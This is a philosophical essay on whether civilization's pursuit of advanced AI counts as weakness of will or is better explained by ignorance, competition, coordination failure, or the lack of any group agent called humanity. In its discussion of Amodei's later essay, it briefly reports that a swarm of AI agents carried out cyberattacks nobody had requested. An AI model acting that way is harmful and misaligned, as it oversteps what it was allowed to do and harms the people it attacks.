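# When treating civilization as a weak-willed agent misleads AI strategy

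## Weakness of will and the explanations it competes with

A person shows weakness of will when she intentionally acts against her own better judgment while free to follow it. Philosophers also call this *akrasia*, a Greek word that older translations render as "incontinence". A common example is a smoker who has thought the matter over, judges it best to quit, and lights a cigarette anyway. Nobody forces her to smoke, and she knows that it damages her lungs.

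The idea of weakness of will comes from the study of individual people, such as a smoker who judges it best to quit but keeps smoking. Some writers now extend it to humanity's handling of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and governments keep building systems that they themselves describe as dangerous, which looks like the smoker's behavior on a very large scale. On this explanation, dangerous AI development continues because humanity fails to act on what it already judges best. A rival explanation, based on incentives, is that each actor gains by continuing, regardless of what would be best for all. Another, based on coordination, is that actors who would stop together cannot count on one another to stop.

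In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle likened the weak-willed (akratic) person to a city that adopts sound decrees and laws but never puts them into practice. He used the city to explain the person. The argument about AI instead uses the person to explain civilization, so it needs a precise account of weakness of will.

### Acting against one's better judgment

Many choices look akratic but are not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Jimmy picks a chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry Wheaties that he knows to be healthier. This isn't puzzling, because health is only one respect in which desserts differ and Jimmy thinks the mousse is better overall. Joseph, however, puzzlingly takes one option while convinced that another is better all things considered. Philosophers use "better judgment" to mean an agent's all-things-considered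 view of what it ought to do.

A person's better judgment can be wrong. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always judged it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry, though she is miserable and has little talent for the work. If Emily quits on an impulse, she acts against her better judgment but does what she has most reason to do. So calling someone weak-willed does not show that the judgment they acted against was a good one.

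Donald Davidson gave the standard modern definition in a 1970 essay. An agent is weak-willed if she does something intentionally, believes she could do something else instead, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. Tappolet's *Weakness of Will*, another encyclopedia entry, adds that the judgment and the act must occur at the same time, since otherwise the agent may have changed her mind. Most philosophers take this condition for granted.

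Socrates thought nobody ever meets such a definition, because people who choose the worse course do so out of ignorance. Aristotle replied that this plainly contradicts the observed facts, but he conceded a good deal to Socrates in his own solution. He held that the weak-willed person has the relevant knowledge only in the way a drunk man knows the verses he is reciting.

Davidson's solution distinguishes two judgments. The smoker judges that her reasons, taken together, favor quitting, but she never concludes outright that quitting is better. Similarly, a detective may grant that the evidence so far points to a suspect without concluding that the suspect did it. The smoker doesn't contradict herself, but she is still irrational, because a rational agent does what her reasons as a whole support. Most later philosophers find this solution too cautious. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is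 deep in a bottle of wine the night before an important task and says outright that it would be best to abstain, but that he is drinking anyway. Sam seems entirely possible, even though he has reached the conclusion that Davidson's smoker does not.

### Giving up a resolution too readily

Richard Holton thinks this whole tradition picked out the wrong failing. Summarizing a 1999 paper in his online *Bibliography*, he describes weakness of will as "an over-ready revision of one's intentions". The intentions that matter most are resolutions, which people form to resist desires they expect to have later. Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003) adds that a weak-willed person revises a resolution unreasonably when faced with the very desires it was supposed to defeat.

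The word "unreasonably" excludes cases where it makes sense to abandon a resolution. If someone resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and drinks after one terrible day, they have not shown weakness, because holding out would have been mere stubbornness.

Each account covers cases that the other does not. A smoker who admits that quitting would be best but has never resolved to quit is akratic by Davidson's definition. On Holton's view she is not weak-willed, because she has no resolution to break. Rocky, a character in May and Holton's *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2010), promised his mother never to play tackle football and thinks it best to keep the promise. He decides to play anyway, then stays home because he is scared. He ends up doing what he judged best, but there is still something feeble about it. Cohen and Handfield, in *Rational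 Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, argue from a similar case that rational agency takes three separate capacities: judging what is best, deciding in line with that judgment, and sticking to the decision. A person can be weak by failing at either of the last two.

The accounts also disagree about a more common case. Holton holds that temptation typically changes judgment as well as desire. A dieter at a party comes to sincerely believe, for about an hour, that one evening off would be best. He is not akratic, because he is acting on his judgment at the time, but he has abandoned his resolution under the pressure it was meant to withstand.

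Ordinary people seem to apply the phrase "weakness of will" with confidence only when someone acts against both their judgment and a resolution. May and Holton gave 97 people around the University of California, Santa Barbara, one of four short stories and asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the character displayed weakness of will. A dieter who ate donuts against both his judgment and his resolution averaged 5.57. A woman who started an affair against her judgment, but broke no resolution, averaged 4.29. A character who broke only a resolution averaged 4.19, and one who did neither averaged 3.08.

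In another experiment, a student called Phil plans to spend an evening reading but goes out with friends instead. Respondents were more inclined to call Phil weak-willed when the friends were going out to pick fights than when they were going to watch a movie. The difference was only about half a point and the respondents were all undergraduates, so this is limited evidence. Still, it is a reason for some care with AI, where people who call conduct weak-willed usually also think it is very bad.

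Davidson's sense best fits the claim about civilization, because that claim is about what humanity supposedly already judges to be best. Holton's sense is more useful when a company or government has made a definite pledge and then dropped it.

### What weakness of will is not

Several other conditions, most plainly ignorance, produce the same outward behavior as weakness of will. If Sam drinks the wine because he thinks it is milk, he needs information, not willpower. Aristotle records an old worry that argument can cure someone who acts on a mistaken conviction but not a weak-willed person, who already agrees with the argument. He himself thought weak-willed people were curable because they tend to regret what they do, unlike the self-indulgent, who stand by their choice.

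A changed judgment is not weakness either, at least in Davidson's sense. A smoker who decides on reflection that the pleasure is worth the risk no longer acts against her own judgment when she smokes. Holton likewise excuses someone who drops a resolution after coming to believe that its premise was false, even if the new belief is unreasonable. His one exception is a belief that the temptation produced as a rationalization. The exception makes sense, but it is very hard for an observer to apply, because people who rationalize give the same reasons as people who have honestly changed their minds.

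Another competing explanation is compulsion, in which the obstacle lies inside the agent. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that Medea, overwhelmed by passion, was unable to do what she judged right. Cohen and Handfield, building on work by Michael Smith, argue that a weak-willed agent has the capacity to bring her decisions into line with her judgment but fails to exercise it, whereas a compelled agent lacks that capacity. Gary Watson thinks the distinction is less clear. He argues that the weak person cannot resist her desire either, and that we blame her because she could have resisted if she had developed normal self-control. But much weakness of will involves no struggle. J. L. Austin's example is a diner at an Oxford High Table who calmly, even with finesse, helps himself to two portions of an ice-cream dessert cut to give one to each guest.

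Lack of power is like compulsion, except that the obstacle lies outside the agent's mind. A woman who plans to run five miles but breaks her leg that morning is not weak-willed when she stays on the couch. Lack of power is much harder to recognize in a company that would like its whole industry to slow down but cannot choose the industry's pace by itself.

Hare adds that the agent may never have held the judgment. People say "I know I ought to" when they mean that respectable people think they should. Such a person claims to accept that standard but acts on her own.

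### Ulysses and the mast

A classic remedy for weakness of will comes from Homer. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear it and survive. He knows that once he hears the song he will want to steer toward it, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he does beg, the crew keep rowing.

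Precommitment means acting now to remove or penalize an option one expects to be tempted by later. A resolution, by contrast, leaves the option in place and relies on the agent to refuse it when the time comes. For example, a smoker who wants to quit could resolve not to smoke the cigarettes in her bag. To precommit, she could hand a friend a thousand dollars to give away if she is caught smoking.

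Holton's account of the smoker shows why resolving to quit is often not enough. Each time, she can reason that no single cigarette does much harm and that she can smoke this one and still give up soon. Both thoughts may be true, but if she reasons this way every time, she never quits, even though she wants to quit more than she wants any particular cigarette. Precommitment avoids this problem by settling the matter before the next cigarette is in front of her. The general approach has some empirical support, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that planning ahead and outside support may do more for self-control than resisting in the moment.

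Tying himself to the mast worked for Ulysses because he foresaw the temptation accurately, and he had rope and a crew who could not hear the song and would obey his earlier order over his later one. It also worked because the danger lay in his own future choices. If three rival captains had been racing through the strait, tying up one of them would not have changed the course of the other two ships.

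### Three developers who do not slow down

Suppose the heads of three AI developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have each said in public that slower development would be safer. Each developer could lengthen its own schedule tomorrow, so why does none of them do it?

It could be weak will. Suppose Alder's leaders have weighed everything, including lost customers and what the other two will probably do, and have concluded that Alder ought to slow down even if it has to do so alone. Nothing stops them from slowing down, but when an exciting launch approaches, they go ahead with it. This satisfies Davidson's definition if a company can hold judgments of its own, which is a question for the theory of group agents. But the public statement isn't enough to show that Alder reached such a judgment. Like Jimmy's "healthier", "safer" names one respect in which an option is better. A developer can sincerely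 believe that a slower pace is safer while judging that going fast is better overall.

Alder could be acting out of ignorance. It accepts in general that slower is safer, but wrongly believes that its next model is too limited to do serious harm. If Alder's leaders knew what the model could do, they would hold it back immediately.

Or the three may disagree in ways that their shared sentence hides. Birch takes "a slower pace" to mean an extra month of testing, and Cedar takes it to mean a halt of several years. Alder agrees that delay would reduce the danger but thinks more people would die for lack of the medical advances it held back. Each acts on its own judgment. They share only the wording, so there is no common judgment that they are acting against.

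Another explanation is that each party gains from racing at others' expense. All three would rather everyone slowed down than continue the present race, but each does better for itself by continuing, whatever the others do. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. If Birch and Cedar slow down, Alder can take their customers by racing, and if they race, Alder avoids falling behind by racing too. Alder keeps the profits, while most of the added danger falls on other people.

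Lastly, the developers may lack assurance about one another. If Alder expected Birch and Cedar to slow, it would rather slow too than exploit their restraint, and they feel the same way. But none of them can see inside the others' data centers, and each thinks that slowing alone would give the lead to a less careful rival and make nobody safer. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers restraint if and only if it expects restraint from the others.

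Public statements and release dates would look the same under all five explanations, so they cannot settle which one is true. It helps more to ask what Alder would do if it learned for certain that Birch and Cedar had slowed down. If Alder lacked only assurance, it would slow down too. If private gain was driving it, it would speed ahead. If Alder is weak-willed, it may well carry on as before, because it already accepted that it had sufficient reason to slow down and did not act on it.

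Private gain and lack of assurance are both forms of collective action problem. A group faces such a problem when all its members would be better off if enough of them did their part, but each member, deciding alone, has good reason not to. Nobody in the group has to be weak, confused or mistaken. All three developers can follow their own better judgment and still arrive at an outcome that none of them wants, whereas in a case of weak will somebody acts against their own better judgment.

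Each of these explanations calls for a different remedy. Weak will calls for precommitment, ignorance calls for better evidence, and disagreement calls for argument or an accepted way of deciding. Private gain calls for rules that make racing less profitable, and lack of assurance calls for a way to check that the others have slowed. A binding pledge by Alder alone makes sense if Alder is weak-willed, but if the problem is private gain, the pledge mostly lets Birch and Cedar get ahead.

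## The argument that civilization is weak-willed about AI

Writers who treat humanity as a single agent with a flawed character rarely call it weak-willed. Most call it immature or lacking in wisdom, and some call it drunk. None of these is the same as weakness of will, so it helps to check what each writer claims before building an argument on it.

### Humanity as an adolescent

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, studies existential risks, which are threats to humanity's entire future, such as extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all".

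Ord compares humanity to a teenager because a typical species lasts about a million years and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, which puts it in its teens on the scale of one human life. On that scale, he writes in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020), a four-year election cycle is like the next four hours, and a visionary who thinks three elections ahead is planning for half a day. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and he thinks humanity is running that risk like a teenager who gambles the rest of his life on the next few hours.

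In *The Precipice*, Ord writes of "civilizational virtues and vices", meaning dispositions of humanity as a whole, such as patience or imprudence, that help or hurt its chances of flourishing. Sandberg (2025), who defends the idea that a civilization can have a character, reprints the passage that introduces the term in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*. Ord leaves open in that passage how seriously to take the idea. Such traits might have fundamental moral significance, or one could treat them "simply as a useful way of diagnosing important weakness in our character". "Weakness" here covers any flaw. Sandberg's gloss on the passage mentions self-discipline, which is close to strength of will, but Ord does not say in the passage that humanity acts against its own judgment.

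Ord also concedes in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (2020) that humanity is not a coherent agent, because people disagree deeply about what to do and constantly compete. He replies that this is true of every collective agent, and that we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. He wants to ask what people could accomplish together and which responsibilities they share. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he adds that asking what humanity should do brings in past and future generations, whom we forget when we ask only what our own country should do.

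A question like that can have an answer even if nobody can act on it. We can say that the crowd in a burning theater should leave row by row without supposing that the crowd has a mind. So Ord can use the perspective of humanity for moral advice without first proving that humanity makes decisions.

Ord's adolescent is mostly ignorant and imprudent rather than weak-willed. A boy who dives into a quarry without thinking about rocks is reckless, but he is weak-willed only if he has judged it best not to dive. Ord calls humanity impulsive and careless, and compares it with young people whom adults steer away from dangers "that they do not yet understand". He comes closest to describing weak will when he remarks that we struggle to act in concert even when it is obvious that we must. "Obvious" suggests that we have judged what is best, but failing to act *in concert* sounds much more like a coordination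 problem. *The Precipice* likewise lists coordination among the things humanity lacks, along with maturity and foresight.

Ord's remedies fit this reading. He told Fitch that humanity can gain wisdom, prudence and patience only through new institutions, and suggested seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for representatives of future generations.

### Amodei's test of maturity

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, begins *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) with a scene from the film *Contact*. In it, an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei then asks whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power that AI is about to give us.

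The essay contains several diagnoses, none of which is weakness of will. Amodei complains that some US policymakers deny that AI poses any risks, and says that humanity needs to wake up, which would be a cure for ignorance. He also describes a trap in which AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization can hardly restrain it. He explains this in terms of political economy, although the phrase suggests temptation. With trillions of dollars a year at stake, even simple safety measures are hard to adopt. He also expects that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

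Amodei turns to the language of character at the end, where he writes that the outcome will depend on "our character and our determination as a species". He calls for enough people to stand on principle even when this threatens their economic interests. This appeals to courage, and perhaps to willpower. But someone who declines to give up their income for the common good may be selfish without being weak-willed, because they may have judged that they shouldn't have to give it up.

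A bigger obstacle to reading the essay as a charge of weak will is that failing to do the impossible isn't weakness of will. In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He thought democracies could at most slow it slightly, if they denied advanced chips to their authoritarian rivals.

By September, Amodei had changed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He seems to have revised his judgment in light of new evidence. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, a step that Anthropic took alone. It then calls for coordination among companies in democratic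 countries, and finally for coordination with authoritarian governments. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Treebeard's problem is that he is slow, but he has the wisdom that Ord thinks humanity lacks.

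### Diet, screens and drink

Popular writers come closer to actually accusing civilization of weak will. The clearest example is Lattris' blog post *Knowledge Doesn't Equal Action*, a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a pause in AI development. Lattris sees two obstacles to a pause. The first is that every country and laboratory would have to unite, which history gives little reason to expect. The "harder" one is that "Knowing doesn't stop us": people eat poorly, exercise too little and spend too much time on screens even though they know these habits are bad for them.

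That is almost the same as the smoker's case. But the evidence that people hold the relevant judgment is only a bet that most would call superintelligence a threat. Thinking something is a threat is also much weaker than concluding that, all things considered, one ought to act on it.

Lattris then gives two explanations for the inaction. One is that hardly anyone has experienced the danger "in a way their body understands", which resembles Aristotle's drunk man reciting verses. The other is that people are busy worrying about food and rent, which isn't a failure of will. A tenant who spends her evening worrying about rent instead of superintelligence may be following her own better judgment. The diet comparison also fails here, because someone who eats badly can eat better tomorrow, but the tenant cannot slow down AI by resolving to.

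In *We are Drunk*, Elkus uses a stronger metaphor, in which humanity is drunk on the benefits of technology, is becoming addicted, and will make whatever excuses it needs to keep the supply coming. Elkus imagines aliens laughing at us because we are "self-aware of all of this, yet seemingly helpless".

Weak will is compatible with self-awareness but not with helplessness. If addicts lose control, as Elkus says, they are compelled rather than weak-willed. Drunkenness differs from both because it can impair judgment itself. Elkus also blames an economic and political system that rewards whoever builds the most powerful tools, along with arms races and "multi-polar traps", in which competitors keep doing what harms them all because any who stopped alone would fall behind. He may be right about all of these, but they need different remedies, since even a competitor with sound judgment and self-control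 has a reason to keep racing.

In *Weakness of Political Will*, Hernandez Flowerman attributes weakness of will in the strict sense to collectives. She develops an account of akrasia for group agents, and argues that people who blame inaction on a "lack of political will" are blaming a kind of akratic failure. But she is writing about governments, institutions and other political collectives, not humanity.

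### The argument in numbered steps

None of these writers sets out the full argument that humanity is weak-willed about AI. The strongest version one can assemble from what they say goes like this:

1. Humanity is an agent.
2. Humanity judges that, all things considered, it should develop AI more cautiously than it does.
3. Humanity is able to develop AI more cautiously.
4. Humanity intentionally develops AI less cautiously anyway.
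5. So humanity is weak-willed about AI.

The conclusion follows, because premises 2 to 4 are just Davidson's definition applied to a very large agent.

Each premise has some support. Ord is right that internal conflict alone does not stop a company or a country from counting as an agent. In support of the judgment in premise 2, the head of a leading developer has said that the industry must slow down, and Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. For premise 3, Elkus points out that humanity stopped using chlorofluorocarbons, which were cheap and effective refrigerants, once they had damaged the ozone layer. Premise 4 seems almost too obvious to argue for, since people build data centers deliberately.

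It is less obvious that *humanity* builds data centers. The pace of AI could be an unintended by-product of many intentional acts, like a traffic jam caused by drivers who are each trying to get home.

The argument is valid only if "humanity" means the same thing in every line, but the support for its premises comes from different people. Suppose the public wants more caution, governments have the power to impose it, and companies build the AI. Then it could easily be that none of them has acted against its own judgment. Ord's definition of humanity makes this problem worse because it includes "all of us over all time", and most of those people are dead or not yet born, so they have no view about AI to act against.

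### From diagnosis to remedy

Suppose all the premises are true. People who accept the diagnosis usually want to add that humanity needs more self-control, but this doesn't follow without a further premise:

6. More self-control by humanity would lead it to develop AI more cautiously, and would do so better than the alternatives.

A premise like this is plausible for an individual smoker, because she can give a friend money that she forfeits if she lapses, but humanity has no one outside itself to hold the money. Ord similarly says that humanity, unlike a real adolescent, has no caring guardian.

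Self-control by humanity could mean that some people restrain others through laws, treaties and inspections. Premise 6 is then quite believable, but someone who thought the whole problem was competition would recommend the same measures, so the diagnosis of weak will adds very little. Self-control could also mean that each company and person shows more resolve. That would be a distinctive recommendation, but Premise 6 is then much harder to believe, since more resolve at Alder does nothing by itself to slow Birch and Cedar. I suspect that much of the appeal of "more self-control" comes from people understanding it in the second sense but defending it in the first.

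Self-control is also only as good as the judgment it enforces. More self-control would only have kept Emily in her chemistry doctorate. If the cautious judgment about AI is wrong, a more self-controlled humanity would do more harm. Anyone who prescribes self-control also needs to argue that caution is right, because a diagnosis of weak will doesn't establish that.

### Literal, as-if and rhetorical readings

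How much any of this matters depends on what someone means by calling humanity weak-willed.

On a literal reading, humanity has judgments and intentions, and they conflict. To refute this, a critic would have to show that humanity has no procedure for forming judgments of its own, or that it has formed no judgment about the pace of AI. Ord's admission that humanity is not a coherent agent already counts against this reading to some degree.

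On a more modest, as-if reading, humanity behaves *as if* it were a weak-willed agent, and treating it as one helps us predict what it will do and choose remedies. Chess players do something similar when they say that a computer wants to protect its queen. Sandberg cites the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who thinks we can credit corporate agents with as-if faculties, pooled from those of their members, without supposing that they have minds. Ord's phrase "useful way of diagnosing" fits this reading best.

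Bad predictions and failed remedies count against treating humanity as if it were a weak-willed agent, but its lack of a mind does not. For example, a single agent has no rivals, so this model gives no reason to expect developers to slow down when they learn for certain that their competitors have. If developers reliably do this, a model with several separate players is more useful and should replace the single-agent one.

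Read as rhetoric, the comparison is meant to make people care. Elkus presumably doesn't think humanity is literally drunk. It would be silly to object that such a metaphor is false, but the metaphor can still do harm if it leads people to blame themselves for decisions that a few executives make, or to conclude that civilization, like an addict, can't help itself. Karpf raises a related worry about Amodei's "we". He asks *who* should pace the frontier and whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race.

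Problems start when a writer switches between readings. A writer may answer doubts about whether humanity is an agent by saying "it's only a metaphor," but then the metaphor can't support a prescription. Elkus has this problem when he says that we must begin by acknowledging our collective drunkenness. Admitting the problem is a familiar first step for a person who drinks too much, but whether it would help with an arms race depends on how arms races work, and we can't learn that from the metaphor.

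### What the comparison gets right

Calling humanity weak-willed still has some value, because it implies that we could have done otherwise. Anyone who uses the phrase this way has to reject the idea that the course of technology is fated. Ord explicitly denies that he is telling a fable about hubris and inevitable downfall. He argues that the greatest risks come from our own actions, so we can pull back if we choose.

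The adolescence metaphor is weaker on this point, because nobody chooses whether to go through adolescence. In January 2026 Amodei called humanity's rite of passage inevitable, and thought powerful AI probably became inevitable once people invented the transistor. By November he was stressing choice instead, and rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. One can also reject fatalism without treating humanity as an agent. Karpf, for example, says that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what markets reward.

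The comparison also implies that people can achieve restraint. This is a useful corrective to talk about races that treats competitors' incentives as impossible to resist. Companies had commercial reasons to produce chlorofluorocarbons too, but governments agreed to phase them out.

Finally, it refers to an interest that people share. Ord's examples include the eradication of smallpox, which no country could have achieved alone, and he extends the shared interest to future generations, who cannot vote or bargain. People who explain the AI race by competition must also assume a shared interest. If the three developers did not all prefer joint restraint to a race, they would have nothing to coordinate on, and verifying each other's promises would not help.

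## Which groups can be agents, and whether humanity is one

The first premise of the argument is that humanity is an agent. People can do things in groups, such as moving pianos, but weakness of will requires more, because a weak-willed agent acts against its own judgment. If "the group's judgment" is only shorthand for what most members think, the group has no judgment of its own to act against, even if its members dislike the result. A group agent has a decision procedure that gives it its own aims and judgments, which persist as members change.

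### A decision that every member rejects

The best-known argument that such groups exist begins with a puzzle about voting. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines three employees who own their company together. They have to decide whether to give up a pay raise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. All three agree that the sacrifice is worth making if the danger is serious, the safety measure would work, and each of them can bear the loss, but not otherwise. They vote like this:

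| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the measure work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can each of us bear the loss? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we give up the raise? | No | No | No | No |

All three reason well. A doubts that the measure would work, B doubts that the danger is serious, and C can't spare the money, so each opposes the sacrifice. But each premise has two supporters. If the chair holds a vote on each premise and derives the decision from the results, the company will give up the raise even though all three oppose doing so.

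Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalizes a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts. Most judges may agree that there was a valid contract, and most that the defendant breached it, while most also find the defendant not liable. The employees could avoid overruling themselves by voting directly on the sacrifice. But then their company would hold that the danger is serious, the measure works and the cost is bearable, and also that it should not pay for the measure.

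Changing the voting rule would not solve this problem. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected in this way, no rule can do four things at once: accept any consistent views members hold, give every member equal weight, treat every question alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. Majority voting on every question can produce inconsistent answers. Requiring unanimity leaves the set of answers incomplete, since most groups would then decide very little. Voting only on the premises does not treat every question alike, because the group deduces the conclusion instead of voting on it.

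The dilemma also arises for groups that never vote on their reasons, because new decisions can conflict with past ones. A political party might promise in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September, its members could easily vote to spend more on everything else too, even if each member favors a coherent budget. A party that let all three decisions stand would become a laughing-stock, as Pettit puts it, so parties mostly let old commitments limit new ones. He calls a group integrated when it keeps its decisions consistent in this way, even when that means overruling its members.

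Pettit infers that integrated groups have minds of their own, in a modest sense. When the three employees vote on the premises, their company judges that it should make the sacrifice even though none of them does, so its judgment can't be a summary of theirs. This counts against the philosopher Anthony Quinton's view that ascribing a belief to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to all or most of its members. What the company thinks is still fixed by what the employees think and which procedure they accept. Pettit describes such corporate persons as "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic". They have no perceptions or feelings, and they form views only on matters that bear on their purposes. So a company can have a view on its own release schedule without having one on how fast the world should develop AI.

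### Which groups can be weak-willed

In a companion piece, *Akrasia, collective and individual*, Pettit asks which groups can fail in the way that weak-willed people do. He counts an agent as akratic when its beliefs, intentions or other attitudes require a response and it fails to respond even though conditions for responding are normal. He argues that three kinds of group cannot be akratic: mere collections, mere aggregations and ordered aggregations.

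His work on group minds gives examples that seem to fit. The pedestrians on a street are a mere collection. The public, as an opinion poll describes it, looks like an aggregation. It may favor both lower taxes and more spending on defense and everything else, but nobody can fault it for this inconsistency as they would fault a political party, since each person polled may be consistent. A club that agrees to treat whatever the majority wants on the day as the club's view has some order, but nothing that makes its views consistent. None of these groups has undertaken to make its attitudes fit together, so it breaks no commitment when they conflict.

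Pettit describes akrasia as a "constitutional disorder" in which an agent presents itself as unified and then fails to be. Integrated groups can be akratic because they do present themselves as unified. Pettit takes the idea from Plato, who compared the constitution of a city with that of a soul.

Suppose, in the pay sacrifice example, that the company has decided by the vote on premises to give up the raise. C, who runs the payroll, still thinks this is a mistake and pays out the raise anyway. A and B agree with her and say nothing. C isn't weak-willed, because she has followed her own better judgment, but her company has acted against its judgment. Silver (2024), in *Corporate Weakness of Will*, reports that Pettit thinks virtuous members are as likely to cause group akrasia as selfish ones.

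Silver thinks Pettit's definition is too broad, because it might also count compulsive behavior as weakness of will. This seems partly unfair, since Pettit excludes ineradicable compulsion. Silver also objects that when staff act independently, the company may just be failing to respond to its reasons, which isn't obviously weakness. This objection is harder to answer. Davidson's definition is stricter, and Pettit's test is most useful for ruling out groups before applying it. A group that cannot have judgments of its own cannot be weak-willed on either definition. If a group can have them, anyone who calls it weak-willed still has to show that it freely acted against them.

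### A company, a government, an industry and a species

*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) gives a checklist that is easier to apply to real organizations. A group agent pursues its goals flexibly as circumstances change. Its members knowingly play the parts it gives them, though some may do so only for the wage. It has a voice, which may be an authorized spokesperson's or one that the members construct. These features enable it to make and keep commitments.

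A group can act together without being an agent. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but they have a plan for only that situation and no procedure for making other plans. So there is no answer to what the group would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff.

An AI company easily qualifies as an agent. Alder, for example, can sign a ten-year lease on a data center and remain bound by it after everyone who signed has left. If it promises in March to test every model for six weeks, and in June announces a launch date that leaves only two weeks for testing, people can fairly ask which it means. But Alder's judgment is harder to identify than one might expect, because only authorized people can speak for it. Its chief executive may be giving a personal opinion on a podcast, and an open letter from its engineers doesn't express the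 company's view.

A national government also passes, though less clearly. It signs treaties that later governments inherit, and Pettit counts states as group agents. A government can still be an agent even though one ministry may subsidize data centers while another drafts limits on them. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, adopts a test from the philosopher Carol Rovane, on which a group agent exists once there is a commitment to reaching a consistent set of group-level beliefs and aims, even if the group hasn't reached one yet. A government that expects its cabinet or courts to resolve such contradictions has that commitment.

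The AI industry is not a group agent. Each of its companies is an agent, but no board decides for all of them and nobody has the job of making their plans consistent. If Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed to cap the size of the systems they train, they would be like the strangers on the beach. Their agreement would not cover what to do if a fourth developer appeared or somebody found a way to build a dangerous system under the cap. To become a group agent, they would have to set up a body with the authority to decide such things.

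Humanity fails even more clearly. It has no authorized spokesperson or procedure for reaching decisions. Most people who buy or work on AI products have never heard of any plan of humanity's, so they can hardly be going along with one. The United Nations has officers and procedures and is probably a group agent, but it does not run the world's AI companies.

This also answers Ord's point that every collective agent contains conflict. Humanity fails to qualify as an agent because no one has the task of settling its disputes about AI, not because it has disputes. In a company with feuding departments, somebody has the task of ending the feud.

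### Sandberg's case for civilization

Sandberg is more hopeful. He defines a civilization as a cohesive social structure, coordinated across time and space, that changes its environment in an organized way for lasting reasons. He argues that past civilizations had distinct characters. Viking colonists wintered and settled where an opportunity arose, Greek cities planned their colonies, and the Chinese empire expanded mainly by integrating and governing territory. They differed in traits such as patience and willingness to take risks, so he thinks today's global civilization plausibly has a character too, and could have had a different one.

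Perhaps it does, but a character of this kind doesn't require agency. Drivers in one city may be far more aggressive than drivers in another, though neither city's traffic decides anything. Sandberg similarly doubts that the general prosperity markets may bring is a virtue of theirs, because a market does not reflect on what it is doing. Cordell (2016), in *Group Virtues*, goes further and argues that crediting groups with virtues has limited prospects, even for institutions, which are much better organized than a civilization.

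Critics could also say that history follows general laws whatever people intend. The Victorian writer Winwood Reade thought that a single man is free but that the species is "the offspring of necessity". Gas is somewhat similar, because each molecule bounces around in a complicated way, but the bounces average out and make the pressure predictable. If history works like this, civilization does not choose its course.

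Sandberg replies, following Karl Popper, that ideas change history and that nobody can predict an idea before somebody has it. Small events also don't always average out. An earthquake can start when one grain of rock slips. The Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which created the International Monetary Fund and made the dollar the world's reserve currency, depended on who attended and on a fair amount of luck.

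That reply raises the opposite worry, that history is a series of accidents, too disorderly for civilization to act on reasons. Sandberg answers that people build institutions to reduce uncertainty. Large institutions process information and coordinate action on an enormous scale, as the Catholic Church did in medieval Europe.

Both answers meet the objections, but neither makes civilization an agent. An outcome that could have gone otherwise need not have been anyone's choice, as with an earthquake. Where these examples do involve decisions, a group smaller than civilization made them, such as the delegates at Bretton Woods. The medieval Church easily passes Pettit's tests because it had officers, doctrines and a pope to speak for it, but that shows only that the Church was an agent, not that medieval Europe was.

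Sandberg calls humanity's present capacity to control its actions through rational reflection "questionable". An autonomous agent needs this capacity, so he does not claim that humanity is fully one yet. Humanity can reflect through its institutions, but they don't sufficiently control what it does, because the world consists of states in a "semi-anarchic" system. He thinks the capacity is growing, and mentions the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons.

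In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom calls this the semi-anarchic default condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use a hugely destructive technology if they could. As Sandberg reads him, Bostrom worries that such a world lacks the structure to act as one on certain global risks. A world with that structure might be what Bostrom calls a singleton, which has one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton would make premise 1 true, but it could still be foolish or cruel.

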